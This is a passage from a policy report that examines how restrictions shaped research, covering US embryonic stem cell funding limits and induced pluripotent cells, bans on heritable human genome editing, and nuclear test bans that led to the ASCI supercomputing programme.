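Countries in the constrained group, which includes Germany, Italy and Japan, typically outlawed at least some of the research. Their share of work on human embryonic stem cells was less than half their share of the other two fields, while the American share was at least as high as in the other fields. This suggests that legal restrictions held research back far more than the American funding limit did. However, public opposition in those countries might have discouraged scientists even without a law.

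Both studies find that American research lagged at first but later caught up, and that American scientists turned to foreign partners. Vakili and colleagues report that almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with scientists in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

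The two studies differ on the size of the loss, partly because one counts papers reporting experiments and the other counts citations. Löser and colleagues found 31 papers worldwide in 2003 that reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells, 14 of them American. The 16 core papers in the citation study averaged about 32 citations each per year, or roughly 500 together. Many of the citing papers were presumably reviews, commentaries or work on other cells, so citations may reflect interest in the field more than experiments in it.

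The studies also cover different periods. Vakili and colleagues pool more than a decade of articles, and because the field grew so fast, most of those articles date from after the recovery. Only 42 appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early loss would barely change the total. Löser and colleagues put the American share at 41.2% from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6% from 2007 to 2011, but their data begin in 2002, so they can't show a drop in 2001.

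Moon and Cho do have figures from before the rule, and these conflict with the citation study. The American share of research on human embryonic stem cells rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–2005, while the American share of RNA interference research fell from 47% to 39%. But the earlier figure for stem cells rests on 14 American papers, and a few more or fewer would change it considerably. The field was too young to provide a firm baseline, so the early loss could have been much smaller than 59%. The evidence that American research had caught up by the end of the decade is stronger, because by then there were hundreds of papers a year.

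### Less work on new cell lines, more on old ones

Totals might also not show a change in what American scientists worked on, so Moon and Cho separated research on making cell lines, which the government would not fund, from research on existing lines, which it would. The American share of research on making lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. Between the first two periods, the American share of research on turning stem cells into specialized cells rose from 25% to 32%. American scientists seem to have moved to the nearest work that the government would fund, which fits Myers's findings on research grants.

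The number of papers on making stem cell lines was again small. Americans contributed to two in the first period, five in the second (2002 to 2005) and 30 in the third. Their output never fell, but at first it grew more slowly than output elsewhere. Four of the five papers in the second period had foreign co-authors. Moon and Cho identified these papers with search terms such as "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells", which may have caught some papers that did not describe new lines.

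The work Americans did not do appears to have moved to other countries. China, South Korea and Britain increased their shares of research on making embryonic stem cell lines between 2002 and 2005. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews from China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. The American rule may therefore have affected the world's supply of cell lines less than one would expect from the fall in the American share.

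Critics also blamed the rule for laboratories' reliance on a few old lines, but laboratories outside the United States preferred a few lines too, including Thomson's. Löser and colleagues attribute this to cumulative advantage, in which scientists choose lines that others have already studied so that they can compare results.

### What happened to companies

A shortage of academic research might be expected to affect industry later, since companies take many ideas from universities. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, examined 521 cell therapy projects that entered trials between 1986 and 2011. American companies started 26 projects in 2002, while foreign companies started 5. In 2005, American companies started 10 and foreign companies started 24, but American companies were ahead again in 2006.

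These are small numbers for a single year, and one or two companies changing their plans could shift them noticeably. The total rose only slightly, from 31 projects in 2002 to 34 in 2005. That is consistent with the industry relocating, but also with a chance run of foreign projects.

The lag is also hard to interpret. American companies started many projects in 2002, the year after the rule, and the low point came in 2005. That delay is plausible if the 2002 projects grew out of earlier research and the rule reduced the supply of later ideas. But in that case the recovery should also have taken years. Huang and Jong attribute the recovery to new state funding, yet according to Furman and colleagues, no state had paid out money for research projects before December 2005. Investors may have responded to the promise of money, or the low point may have had another cause.

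Huang and Jong also compared failure rates, counting a project as failed if the company stopped developing it and found nobody else to take it over. Before 2001, about three quarters of both American and foreign projects failed. Of those begun between 2001 and 2003, 92% of the American projects and 85% of the foreign ones failed. For projects begun between 2004 and 2008, the rates were 67% and 75%. The gap for 2001 to 2003 amounts to about four of the 52 American projects. It grows to 12 percentage points and is clearly significant only in the statistical model with the most controls.

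American universities' share of the world's cell therapy deals fell from 15.8% in 1998–2000 to 10.3% in 2001–2003. The number of deals they took part in barely changed, from about 10 to 11, so their share fell because other organizations made more deals.

The data cover all cell therapy, and embryonic stem cells were a small part of it. About 43% of the projects that began between 1997 and 2011 used the patient's own cells, which do not come from embryos. If the rule reduced the number of projects, it probably did so mainly by making investors nervous about the whole field. Huang and Jong suggest that investors take cues from federal policy but leave this for others to test. The evidence that the rule harmed companies is weaker than the evidence that it delayed academic research.

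### Replacement money from California and other states

In 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008, so the bonds equalled about 34 years of federal spending at that rate, although they also covered other stem cells. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey had begun funding the research by 2006, and Maryland and New York followed.

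State money arrived slowly. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, but Furman and colleagues report that only a limited fraction of what states had approved had become research grants by then. State money therefore can't be the reason American research began to recover in 2004. Private donations and foreign partners are more likely reasons.

State funding probably supported the later growth. Until about 2007, publications followed similar trends in states that had funded the research early, late or never. After that, they rose steeply in the early group and fell in the states that provided no funding. The late group fell behind at first, then recovered once its funding began. The states that funded the research also tended to have strong universities, which might have published more anyway, but the timing suggests that the money mattered. The decline in states without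 funding suggests that some research moved between states. California eventually produced 30% of the publications and Massachusetts 12%.

The federal limits may have increased total spending on stem cell research. Supporters of Proposition 71 could present it as a way to replace missing federal money, and voters might not have approved $3 billion without that argument. No study appears to have estimated how much the states would have spent if the federal government had not limited its funding.

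### Whether the limits led to induced pluripotent stem cells

In August 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University reported that they had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. They called these induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to become almost any type of cell. The method does not destroy embryos, and it can start from a patient's own cells, which lowers the risk that the patient's immune system will reject the resulting tissue.

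Yamanaka (2009), in *Ekiden to iPS Cells*, describes how his team found the method. By 2004 the team had identified 24 genes that might keep mouse embryonic stem cells in their flexible state. It also had mice whose cells would survive a certain antibiotic only if they became like embryonic stem cells. Takahashi used viruses to insert the genes into connective tissue cells from these mice. No single gene produced survivors, but all 24 together produced several colonies, and further tests showed that four genes were enough. On 20 November 2007, the team and Thomson's group in the United States both reported human iPS cells.

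The development of induced pluripotent stem cells can look like redirection. Five years after the United States restricted funding for research that used embryos, scientists had a substitute that needed none. Aalto-Setälä, Conklin and Lo (2009) noted in *Obtaining Consent for Future Research with Induced Pluripotent Cells* that federal funding for the new cells carried no restrictions and that the President's Council on Bioethics considered them "ethically unproblematic".

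However, Yamanaka's project began in Japan, before the American rule. In *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) recalls setting the goal on starting a first laboratory at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in December 1999, 20 months before Bush's announcement. Yamanaka wanted to avoid both the use of embryos and the problem of immune rejection. Yamanaka also wanted to avoid competing with large, famous laboratories that were already trying to turn embryonic stem cells into specialized ones, because a small newcomer had little chance of beating them. Yamanaka gave this last reason in an interview with the Japan Patent Office as well. Both accounts are recollections from after the discovery, but they agree.

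If any government's rules influenced the choice, Japan's are more likely to have done so than the American rule. Yamanaka remembers human embryonic stem cells as "a distant and forbidden world" at the time. In September 2001 Japan issued guidelines that allowed research on human embryos under certain restrictions, according to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics*. But the first success came with mouse cells, which these rules did not cover. The moral dispute over embryos clearly made a substitute more attractive, but it did not depend on the American rule, and immune rejection would have been a reason to look for one anyway.

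The discovery also relied on the research it was meant to replace. Yamanaka writes that it would have been impossible without the studies of mouse and human embryonic stem cells since 1981, and several of the 24 genes came from such studies. The American rule did not restrict work on mouse cells, and it allowed federal funding for some work on human ones. A broader restriction might have delayed the discovery.

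The rule could still have helped the new method spread once it existed, because scientists who switched to it could get unrestricted federal grants. Löser and colleagues found that American groups produced 67% of papers on induced pluripotent cells in 2008, compared with about 41% of papers on embryonic ones. But the American share of papers on induced pluripotent cells had fallen to 49% by 2011. The American share of papers on RNA interference also started high and later fell, even though that method had no restricted alternative, so American laboratories may simply take up new methods early.

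The existence of a substitute has since become an argument for new limits on embryonic stem cell research. In January, NIH (2026) paused additions to its registry of embryonic lines and asked for comments on how to reduce reliance on such cells, naming induced pluripotent cells among the possible replacements. In April, a federation of American biology societies asked the agency to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Many biologists evidently still see a need for embryonic cells almost 20 years after the first human induced pluripotent cells were made.

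## The ban on pregnancies from edited embryos

Heritable genome editing means starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Most governments with a policy on it forbid it, but scientists may use the same tools to treat patients and, in some countries, to study embryos in the laboratory. Unlike the American limits on stem cell funding, this is clearly a ban on an application. The tools have improved quickly while the ban has been in force.

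### How gene editing works and what the law forbids

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point. The best-known method, CRISPR, dates from 2012. It uses a short guide molecule to lead a protein, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts both strands, and the cell's repair can disable the gene or, if scientists supply a new sequence, rewrite it. Base editing, which the Harvard chemist David Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016, cuts only one strand and changes a single DNA letter into another.

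Gene-editing treatments for patients change body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. An edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Scientists can also edit embryos for research without transferring them to a uterus.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete survey of the law and covers 106 countries. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that employs two of the survey's authors, gives the totals in its statement *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear position.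 Far fewer countries had rules on editing embryos in the laboratory. Twenty-three prohibited it, 11 permitted it and 56 had no policy. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well as laws, so some of the 75 prohibitions may carry no penalty.

Many of these rules are older than the technique. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reported in 2014 that 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells already prohibited heritable changes. Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China was the first to edit human embryos, in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into children. There was never a period when the technique existed and most countries allowed its use, so researchers have no baseline for measuring the ban's effect.

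Congress blocks heritable editing in the United States through a clause that it first added to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in December 2015. A company normally has to apply to the FDA before testing a new treatment on people, and it may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The current wording, in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start and the agency never judges whether the treatment is safe. The clause does not affect laboratory research.

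Congress has to renew the clause each year. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report that the 2027 funding bill, which the House passed in June 2026, includes it. They suggest its inclusion could be a step towards tighter limits, but the 2026 budget already contained the same wording.

### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A court later revealed a third child. He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the children resistant to HIV. In January 2026 he told The New York Times (2026) that all three were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them.

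Later research showed how risky the experiment was. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost long stretches of DNA or the entire chromosome that carried the gene.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing like He Jiankui's, but set no specific criminal penalty, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The court instead convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

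The government closed the gap in 2020. In May it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code, and in December it made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Ethical guidelines issued in July 2024 still rule out clinical research on heritable editing, but they list conditions under which it could begin, including that safety problems be solved and that there be broad social agreement. Zou and colleagues consider these guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policies.

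Lawful gene editing in China continued after the scandal. Chinese scientists have used base editing on embryos in the laboratory since 2017. By 2023, researchers worldwide had registered more than 80 clinical trials using CRISPR on the main American registry, over 20 of them in mainland China. It is unclear from these counts whether there would have been more trials without the scandal. The clearest change was in academic writing on the ethics and regulation of human gene editing. China's largest database of academic articles had fewer than 10 on the subject in 2015 and 205 in 2019.

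### How treatments for patients advanced

In December 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first treatment to use CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. Technicians edit a patient's blood stem cells outside the body, and doctors return them to the patient. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal liver disorder. They used a base editor that scientists had designed for his mutation in about six months. The New York Times describes him as cured, though his doctors said he would need monitoring for life.

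Research on such treatments has grown fast. In *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) found 1,571 articles and reviews published between 2005 and 2025, with the number doubling about every two and a half years. The total includes 357 from 2005 to 2019 and 1,214 from after 2019. By comparison, Zou and colleagues cite a study that found just over 10 papers on editing human embryos in the five years after Huang's experiment.

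This comparison is rough, because the two counts used different methods and cover different periods. The ban on pregnancies can't be the direct cause of the gap, since many countries allow the laboratory work. Donated embryos are scarce, and the Dickey-Wicker amendment bars US federal funding for the work. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities. The ban may have strengthened that agreement by making embryo editing less respectable, but scientists also had safety reasons to hold back.

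Nobody seems to have added up investment in the permitted and banned uses of gene editing, but individual deals give an idea of the scale. In June 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to pay about $1 billion for Verve Therapeutics, which develops base-editing drugs for heart disease. The best-funded company working on heritable editing has raised about $30 million, or 3% of that. If heritable editing accounted for 3% of the expected market and the ban removed all of it, research would fall by at most 4.5% under the lost-revenue formula at the start of this report. The true share could be smaller, because Verve is only one of many companies developing treatments for patients, or larger, because investors would presumably have put more into embryo editing if companies could legally sell it.

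### What embryo research gained from work on patients

Egli's laboratory has since tested base editing on embryos, and its choice of genes is direct evidence of a spillover. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) targeted PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other scientists had studied them closely for treating patients, and both guide molecules had already worked in body cells. Verve's drug also targets PCSK9, and results from a trial in 35 patients came out a week before the embryo study, according to the blog Live in the Future.

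The team compared base editing with CRISPR at the same points in the DNA. In embryos treated with CRISPR, 17 of 48 tests did not detect the targeted stretch of DNA, probably because the cut had removed or rearranged it. All 151 samples from base-edited embryos gave a result of normal length. The two chromosomes that carried the targets were also intact in all 117 base-edited cells the team examined.

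The editing had other problems. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA developed beyond the first few cell divisions. When the team injected it as a protein, 8 of 25 reached a later stage. The team also tested individual cells from nine embryos and found that seven of the embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the edited gene.

The preprint, posted in June 2026, reported no large deletions. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), it reported large deletions, though much less often than with CRISPR, and unpredictable changes elsewhere. Egli concluded that it is "currently not possible" to use the method safely to have children.

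Progress with patients may not solve mosaicism, for example, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the intended edit. A patient with high cholesterol can benefit when a drug edits only some liver cells, so developers have little reason to aim for every cell. In an embryo, however, the unedited cells could form the organ that the disease affects. Technicians can also test a batch of edited blood cells before giving them to a patient, but testing every cell of an embryo would destroy it.

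Scientists can work on some of these problems legally, and for reasons unrelated to edited babies. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge used base editing to show that embryos need the NANOG gene to form the future body. Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* says that such work could improve fertility treatment, and that using the technique to prevent inherited disease in children would currently be illegal in Britain and Australia. This research also provides some of the knowledge a clinic would need to edit embryos for pregnancy.

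### The start-ups and the call for a moratorium

In 2025 three American start-ups announced or discussed plans to edit embryos for pregnancy. One of them, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money that June, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). An excerpt from the same reporting, published by the Genetic Literacy Project, mentions plans for human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where the company might avoid American rules. The second company, Manhattan Genomics, was based in New York.

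The third, Preventive, is based in San Francisco and has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Particle.news' *Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong Back $30 Million Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive* names the United Arab Emirates as a possible location and mentions reports that the company had found an interested couple. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denies working with a couple or preparing to implant an embryo, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*.

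Two of the three companies have closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics operated for about four months, and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that its co-founder Cathy Tie returned the investors' money. A news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. The ban may have contributed by making it harder to raise funds, but young companies often fail for these reasons without a ban.

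In March 2026 Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States. It can't apply for a trial there while the budget clause remains, so it can only do laboratory research. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its method on cells by September. Private money also supports university research. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height, will help pay for the next stage of Egli's work.

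Improvements in the tools helped persuade some founders to start. Harrington told Michigan Public (2025) that "the tools over the past decade have dramatically changed". In a statement quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), he also argues that treating a sick adult usually can't reverse damage that has already happened.

Critics reply that few families need embryo editing. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times that testing makes far more sense than editing, and predicted that editing would appeal to people who want to enhance their children's traits. Testing can't help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, but they are a small market for a company to rely on.

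On 27 May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They argued that evidence of safety was missing, that the technique would be useful in few cases, and that there was no agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). They repeated the call in November because of news of commercial efforts (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt made much the same case in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

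BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the moratorium has no legal force. Most countries with a policy already forbid the practice. The moratorium is more useful as evidence of what the permitted industry wants. DuPont opposed wider limits on CFCs while it earned money from them, but companies that edit patients' cells earn nothing from edited babies, and a scandal could turn the public or regulators against their own products. The companies did not give this as a reason, but it would explain why an industry would ask for limits on its own technology. If that risk is real, the ban may have helped the component technology by separating it from its most controversial use.

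### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

A related treatment, mitochondrial donation, gives some idea of what might have happened without a ban. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. Doctors remove the chromosomes from a donor's egg and replace them with those from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilization. They don't edit any genes, but a girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the FDA treats the American budget clause as covering this technique too.

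Britain legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015, the year Congress added the clause. The British fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and in July 2025 the team there reported eight births in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The United States has had no authorized trial. The contrast with Britain is probably the best available evidence that the clause can delay a treatment, since at least some American doctors wanted to offer mitochondrial donation.

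One of them, John Zhang, ran a fertility clinic in New York and used a version of the technique for a Jordanian couple whose son was born in 2016. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's uterus in Mexico. This was before Congress added the clause, but the FDA already required permission for such treatments. American regulation had therefore already led some work to move abroad.

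Heritable editing might not have followed the same course as mitochondrial donation. Some women carry faulty mitochondria in all their eggs, so testing embryos may not help them, and the medical case for donation is stronger than for most editing. British regulators also approved patients one at a time. Ten years passed between legalization and the report of eight births, so even a country that allowed heritable editing might not see many children born from edited embryos for a long time.

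### Whether the ban slowed, moved or stored up the technology

He Jiankui's three children are the only publicly known births from edited embryos. The bans partly explain why no others are known. Zou and colleagues describe the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov, who wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but had not obtained official approval. The American start-ups that considered Honduras and the United Arab Emirates as locations evidently expected the law at home to stop them. However, most scientists would have refused to use CRISPR on embryos for pregnancy after seeing the damage it caused, even if it had been legal. Before base editing became precise enough to be a plausible alternative, the bans may have prevented only a few reckless attempts.

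Companies have planned to move the work abroad, but none is known to have started a pregnancy there, even though almost a third of the countries in the 2020 survey had no clear prohibition. South Africa published guidelines in May 2024 that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging in tone than those of other countries. An embryo-editing company also needs a skilled fertility clinic, willing parents and investors who accept the risk of scandal, and these may be harder to find than a permissive law. International oversight has not made up for the gaps in national law. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, the World Health Organization planned to review its 2021 recommendations after three years but had published no assessment by the end of 2025.

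A partial overhang exists. If governments lifted the ban tomorrow, a clinic could start with precise editors, tested guide molecules and cheap DNA sequencing, most of which scientists developed for other purposes. It would still lack a reliable way to prevent mosaicism or to check an embryo for rare errors. Laboratory research might provide both while the ban continues. But only births and years of follow-up can show how edited children develop, and the ban prevents doctors from gathering that evidence. The ban therefore fits the strategy of differential development, because it delays a step that only the banned use requires while treatments for patients go ahead.

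That delay holds back only people who are willing to wait for the evidence. He Jiankui did not wait in 2018, when the tools were much cruder. Someone equally reckless could now use a method that causes far less damage, and if the child appeared healthy, others might try it long before anyone knew the long-term effects.

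## Nuclear test bans and the move to computer simulation

Nuclear test bans deprive weapons designers of data, much as the ban on edited embryos keeps doctors from gathering evidence that only births can provide. Test bans forbid an experiment but leave the weapons legal, so they work as an input restriction on weapons design. In 1963 three governments agreed to test only underground, and by 1996 all five of the older nuclear powers had stopped testing. The United States then spent billions of dollars on computers and laboratory experiments to replace its tests, and many people credit that spending with speeding up supercomputing in general.

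### What designers learn from a test

A nuclear test shows whether a device works and how much energy it releases, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101* (2022). It also checks the designers' theory as a whole, under conditions that no laboratory can fully recreate. Larzelere's *Delivering Insight* (2009) describes full-scale tests as the main source of American knowledge about how the weapons worked and how well. Scientists compared each result with their predictions, corrected the theory, and used computers to extrapolate from the test data to other designs. They also had to assure the government that a weapon would not go off in a fire or a transport accident.

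According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, countries conducted the overwhelming majority of nuclear tests to develop weapons or study their effects. A test ban should therefore interfere more with designing new weapons than with maintaining old ones.

### The 1963 treaty moved tests underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end tests in the air, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout was the main public worry, and a fully contained underground explosion releases very little of it, as the United Nations explains. The following counts add up the national figures in Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*:

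| Year | In the air or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1965 | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| 1966 | 9 | 67 | 76 |

The gap in 1959 and 1960 reflects a voluntary pause by the three powers, and testing peaked in 1962 after the pause collapsed. Over longer periods, which give a fairer comparison, the world averaged 45 tests a year from 1951 to 1962, 17% of them underground, and 60 a year from 1964 to 1975, 92% of them underground. France and China, which stayed outside the treaty, carried out all the later atmospheric tests in these figures. France moved its tests underground after 1974 and China after 1980.

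The 1963 treaty changed Soviet practice more than American. In 1962 the United States had already conducted 57 of its 96 tests underground, while the Soviet Union had conducted only one of its 79 there. The American average rose from about 25 tests a year in the twelve years before 1963 to 36 in the twelve years after, while the Soviet average stayed at about 18.

This treaty therefore did little to slow weapons design. Underground explosions were much smaller on average, but both sides were mostly trying to make their weapons smaller and lighter anyway. By the early 1990s, after three decades of underground tests, American warheads were compact enough for a single missile to carry several. The treaty did reduce fallout, though less than one would expect from the counts, because many underground tests leaked radioactive material.

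### The end of testing

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Britain had tested at the American site in Nevada since 1962, so the American moratorium ended British testing too. France and China stopped in 1996. That September, governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

The treaty has still not entered into force, 30 years after President Clinton signed it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It requires ratification by 44 states that have certain nuclear facilities. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Most other countries have ratified the treaty. Tonga became the 179th to do so in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies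 CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a statement by the CTBTO, which prepares the treaty's monitoring system.

Governments conducted about 44 nuclear tests a year in the 1980s, but there have been ten confirmed tests since 1996. India and Pakistan each conducted two in 1998, and North Korea conducted six between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, because yearly tests had already fallen from 47 in 1987 to 14 in 1991 as the Cold War ended. It may have done more to keep testing from resuming than to reduce it in the first place.

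### The programme that replaced tests

Every year the directors of three American laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, tell the president whether the country's nuclear weapons remain safe and reliable. After 1992 they had to do this without nuclear tests, while the weapons aged and technicians replaced worn parts. In 1994 the government set up a programme called stockpile stewardship to give the directors other evidence. When Clinton announced support for a complete test ban in August 1995, he cited the directors' assurance that the programme could replace testing. Without that assurance, a ban would probably have been much harder to defend in Washington.

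The programme combines simulation with experiments that check parts of the physics. In subcritical experiments, scientists study nuclear materials without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress and heat tiny amounts of hydrogen until the atoms fuse, producing data on conditions that otherwise occur only in stars and nuclear explosions. In December 2022, one experiment there released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target, which also interested researchers who hope to generate electricity from fusion.

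The part of the budget that covers most of this research was $2.6 billion in 2020 and $2.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. It rose to $3.3 billion in 2026, and the administration has requested $4.6 billion for 2027, according to the service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The total weapons budget of NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, is $20.4 billion for 2026, so research receives about a sixth. Most of the rest pays for production, maintenance, buildings and security.

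Simulation needed the largest technical advance. Before 1992 the laboratories used fairly simple models, often in one or two dimensions, because a test could show where a model was wrong. Without tests, they wanted three-dimensional models of the whole weapon. Livermore calculated that these would require 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations per second. On slower computers, the simulations would be too coarse for scientists to tell whether a strange result came from a calculation error or from unknown physics.

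The laboratory's fastest computer at the time performed 13.7 billion calculations per second, so the laboratory needed one about 7,300 times faster. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the usual rule of thumb, it would have grown only about a hundredfold in ten years. The government could not wait, because managers expected the last large group of scientists with test experience to begin retiring around 2005. They wanted those scientists to judge whether the new simulations agreed with data from the old tests.

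### From ASCI Red to El Capitan

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) began in 1995 and spent over $5.2 billion in its first decade. About 15% of that, roughly $780 million, went to computers. Most of the rest went to supporting people who wrote the simulations and worked out how to run them on thousands of processors at once.

The first machine, ASCI Red, went to Sandia. Intel built it from 9,216 processors of a type it also sold for desktop computers. Some people doubted that anyone could program such a machine or keep that many parts working together. In December 1996 it became the first computer to exceed one teraflops on the standard Linpack benchmark, and Sandia used it until 2005. IBM's Blue Pacific at Livermore and Silicon Graphics' Blue Mountain at Los Alamos followed in early 1999. That November the three laboratories had the three fastest computers on the TOP500,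 which ranks supercomputers by Linpack score. The combined score of the laboratories' best machines had risen 26-fold in four years.

In 2005 IBM delivered Purple, whose theoretical peak speed met the 100-teraflops goal, and BlueGene/L, with a peak of 360 teraflops. A 25-year review by the Department of Energy (2022) covers the programme's later machines, including Trinity, Sierra and El Capitan. El Capitan, at Livermore, became the fastest computer on the TOP500 in November 2024, with a score about 1.3 million times that of ASCI Red in 1997.

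### What would probably have been built anyway

Claims about the programme's wider influence come mostly from people close to it. Larzelere's history, which Livermore commissioned, credits ASCI with helping to make simulation an equal partner of theory and experiment in science. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reflections on HPC at LLNL* says Purple and BlueGene/L changed how science is done. The trade journalist Russell (2015), in *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, wrote that the stewardship and computing programmes together drove much of American supercomputing for some time. No study appears to have estimated what would have happened without the test ban.

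The supercomputer industry was weak in the mid-1990s, which makes a large effect plausible. Its main customer, the federal government, was cutting spending after the Cold War. Nine companies attended an ASCI workshop in September 1994, and within a year four of them had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business. The programme then offered the others large contracts and chose designs that they could also sell commercially. If the laboratories had still been testing nuclear weapons, they would have found it harder to justify spending so much on computers.

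However, the main technical idea predated the ban. The National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing* describes how the American military research agency DARPA began funding computers with many processors in the 1980s, largely in response to Japanese competition. It later concentrated on machines built from mass-produced processors, which were becoming cheap because so many people bought personal computers. One of these machines was Intel's Paragon, and the team that built it went on to build ASCI Red. The weapons laboratories had also bought advanced computers for decades while they were still testing weapons. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of its day, in 1976.

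By a rough calculation, the programme may have gained about a year. Performance on the TOP500 grew about tenfold every four years between 1993 and 2003. The fastest computer at the start of 1995, a Fujitsu machine in Japan, scored 0.17 teraflops. At the average rate of growth, the record would have reached one teraflops in early 1998 and 100 in early 2006. ASCI Red passed one teraflops more than a year early. BlueGene/L passed 100 in June 2005, about eight months early, and its score of about 137 teraflops was more than a year ahead of the trend.

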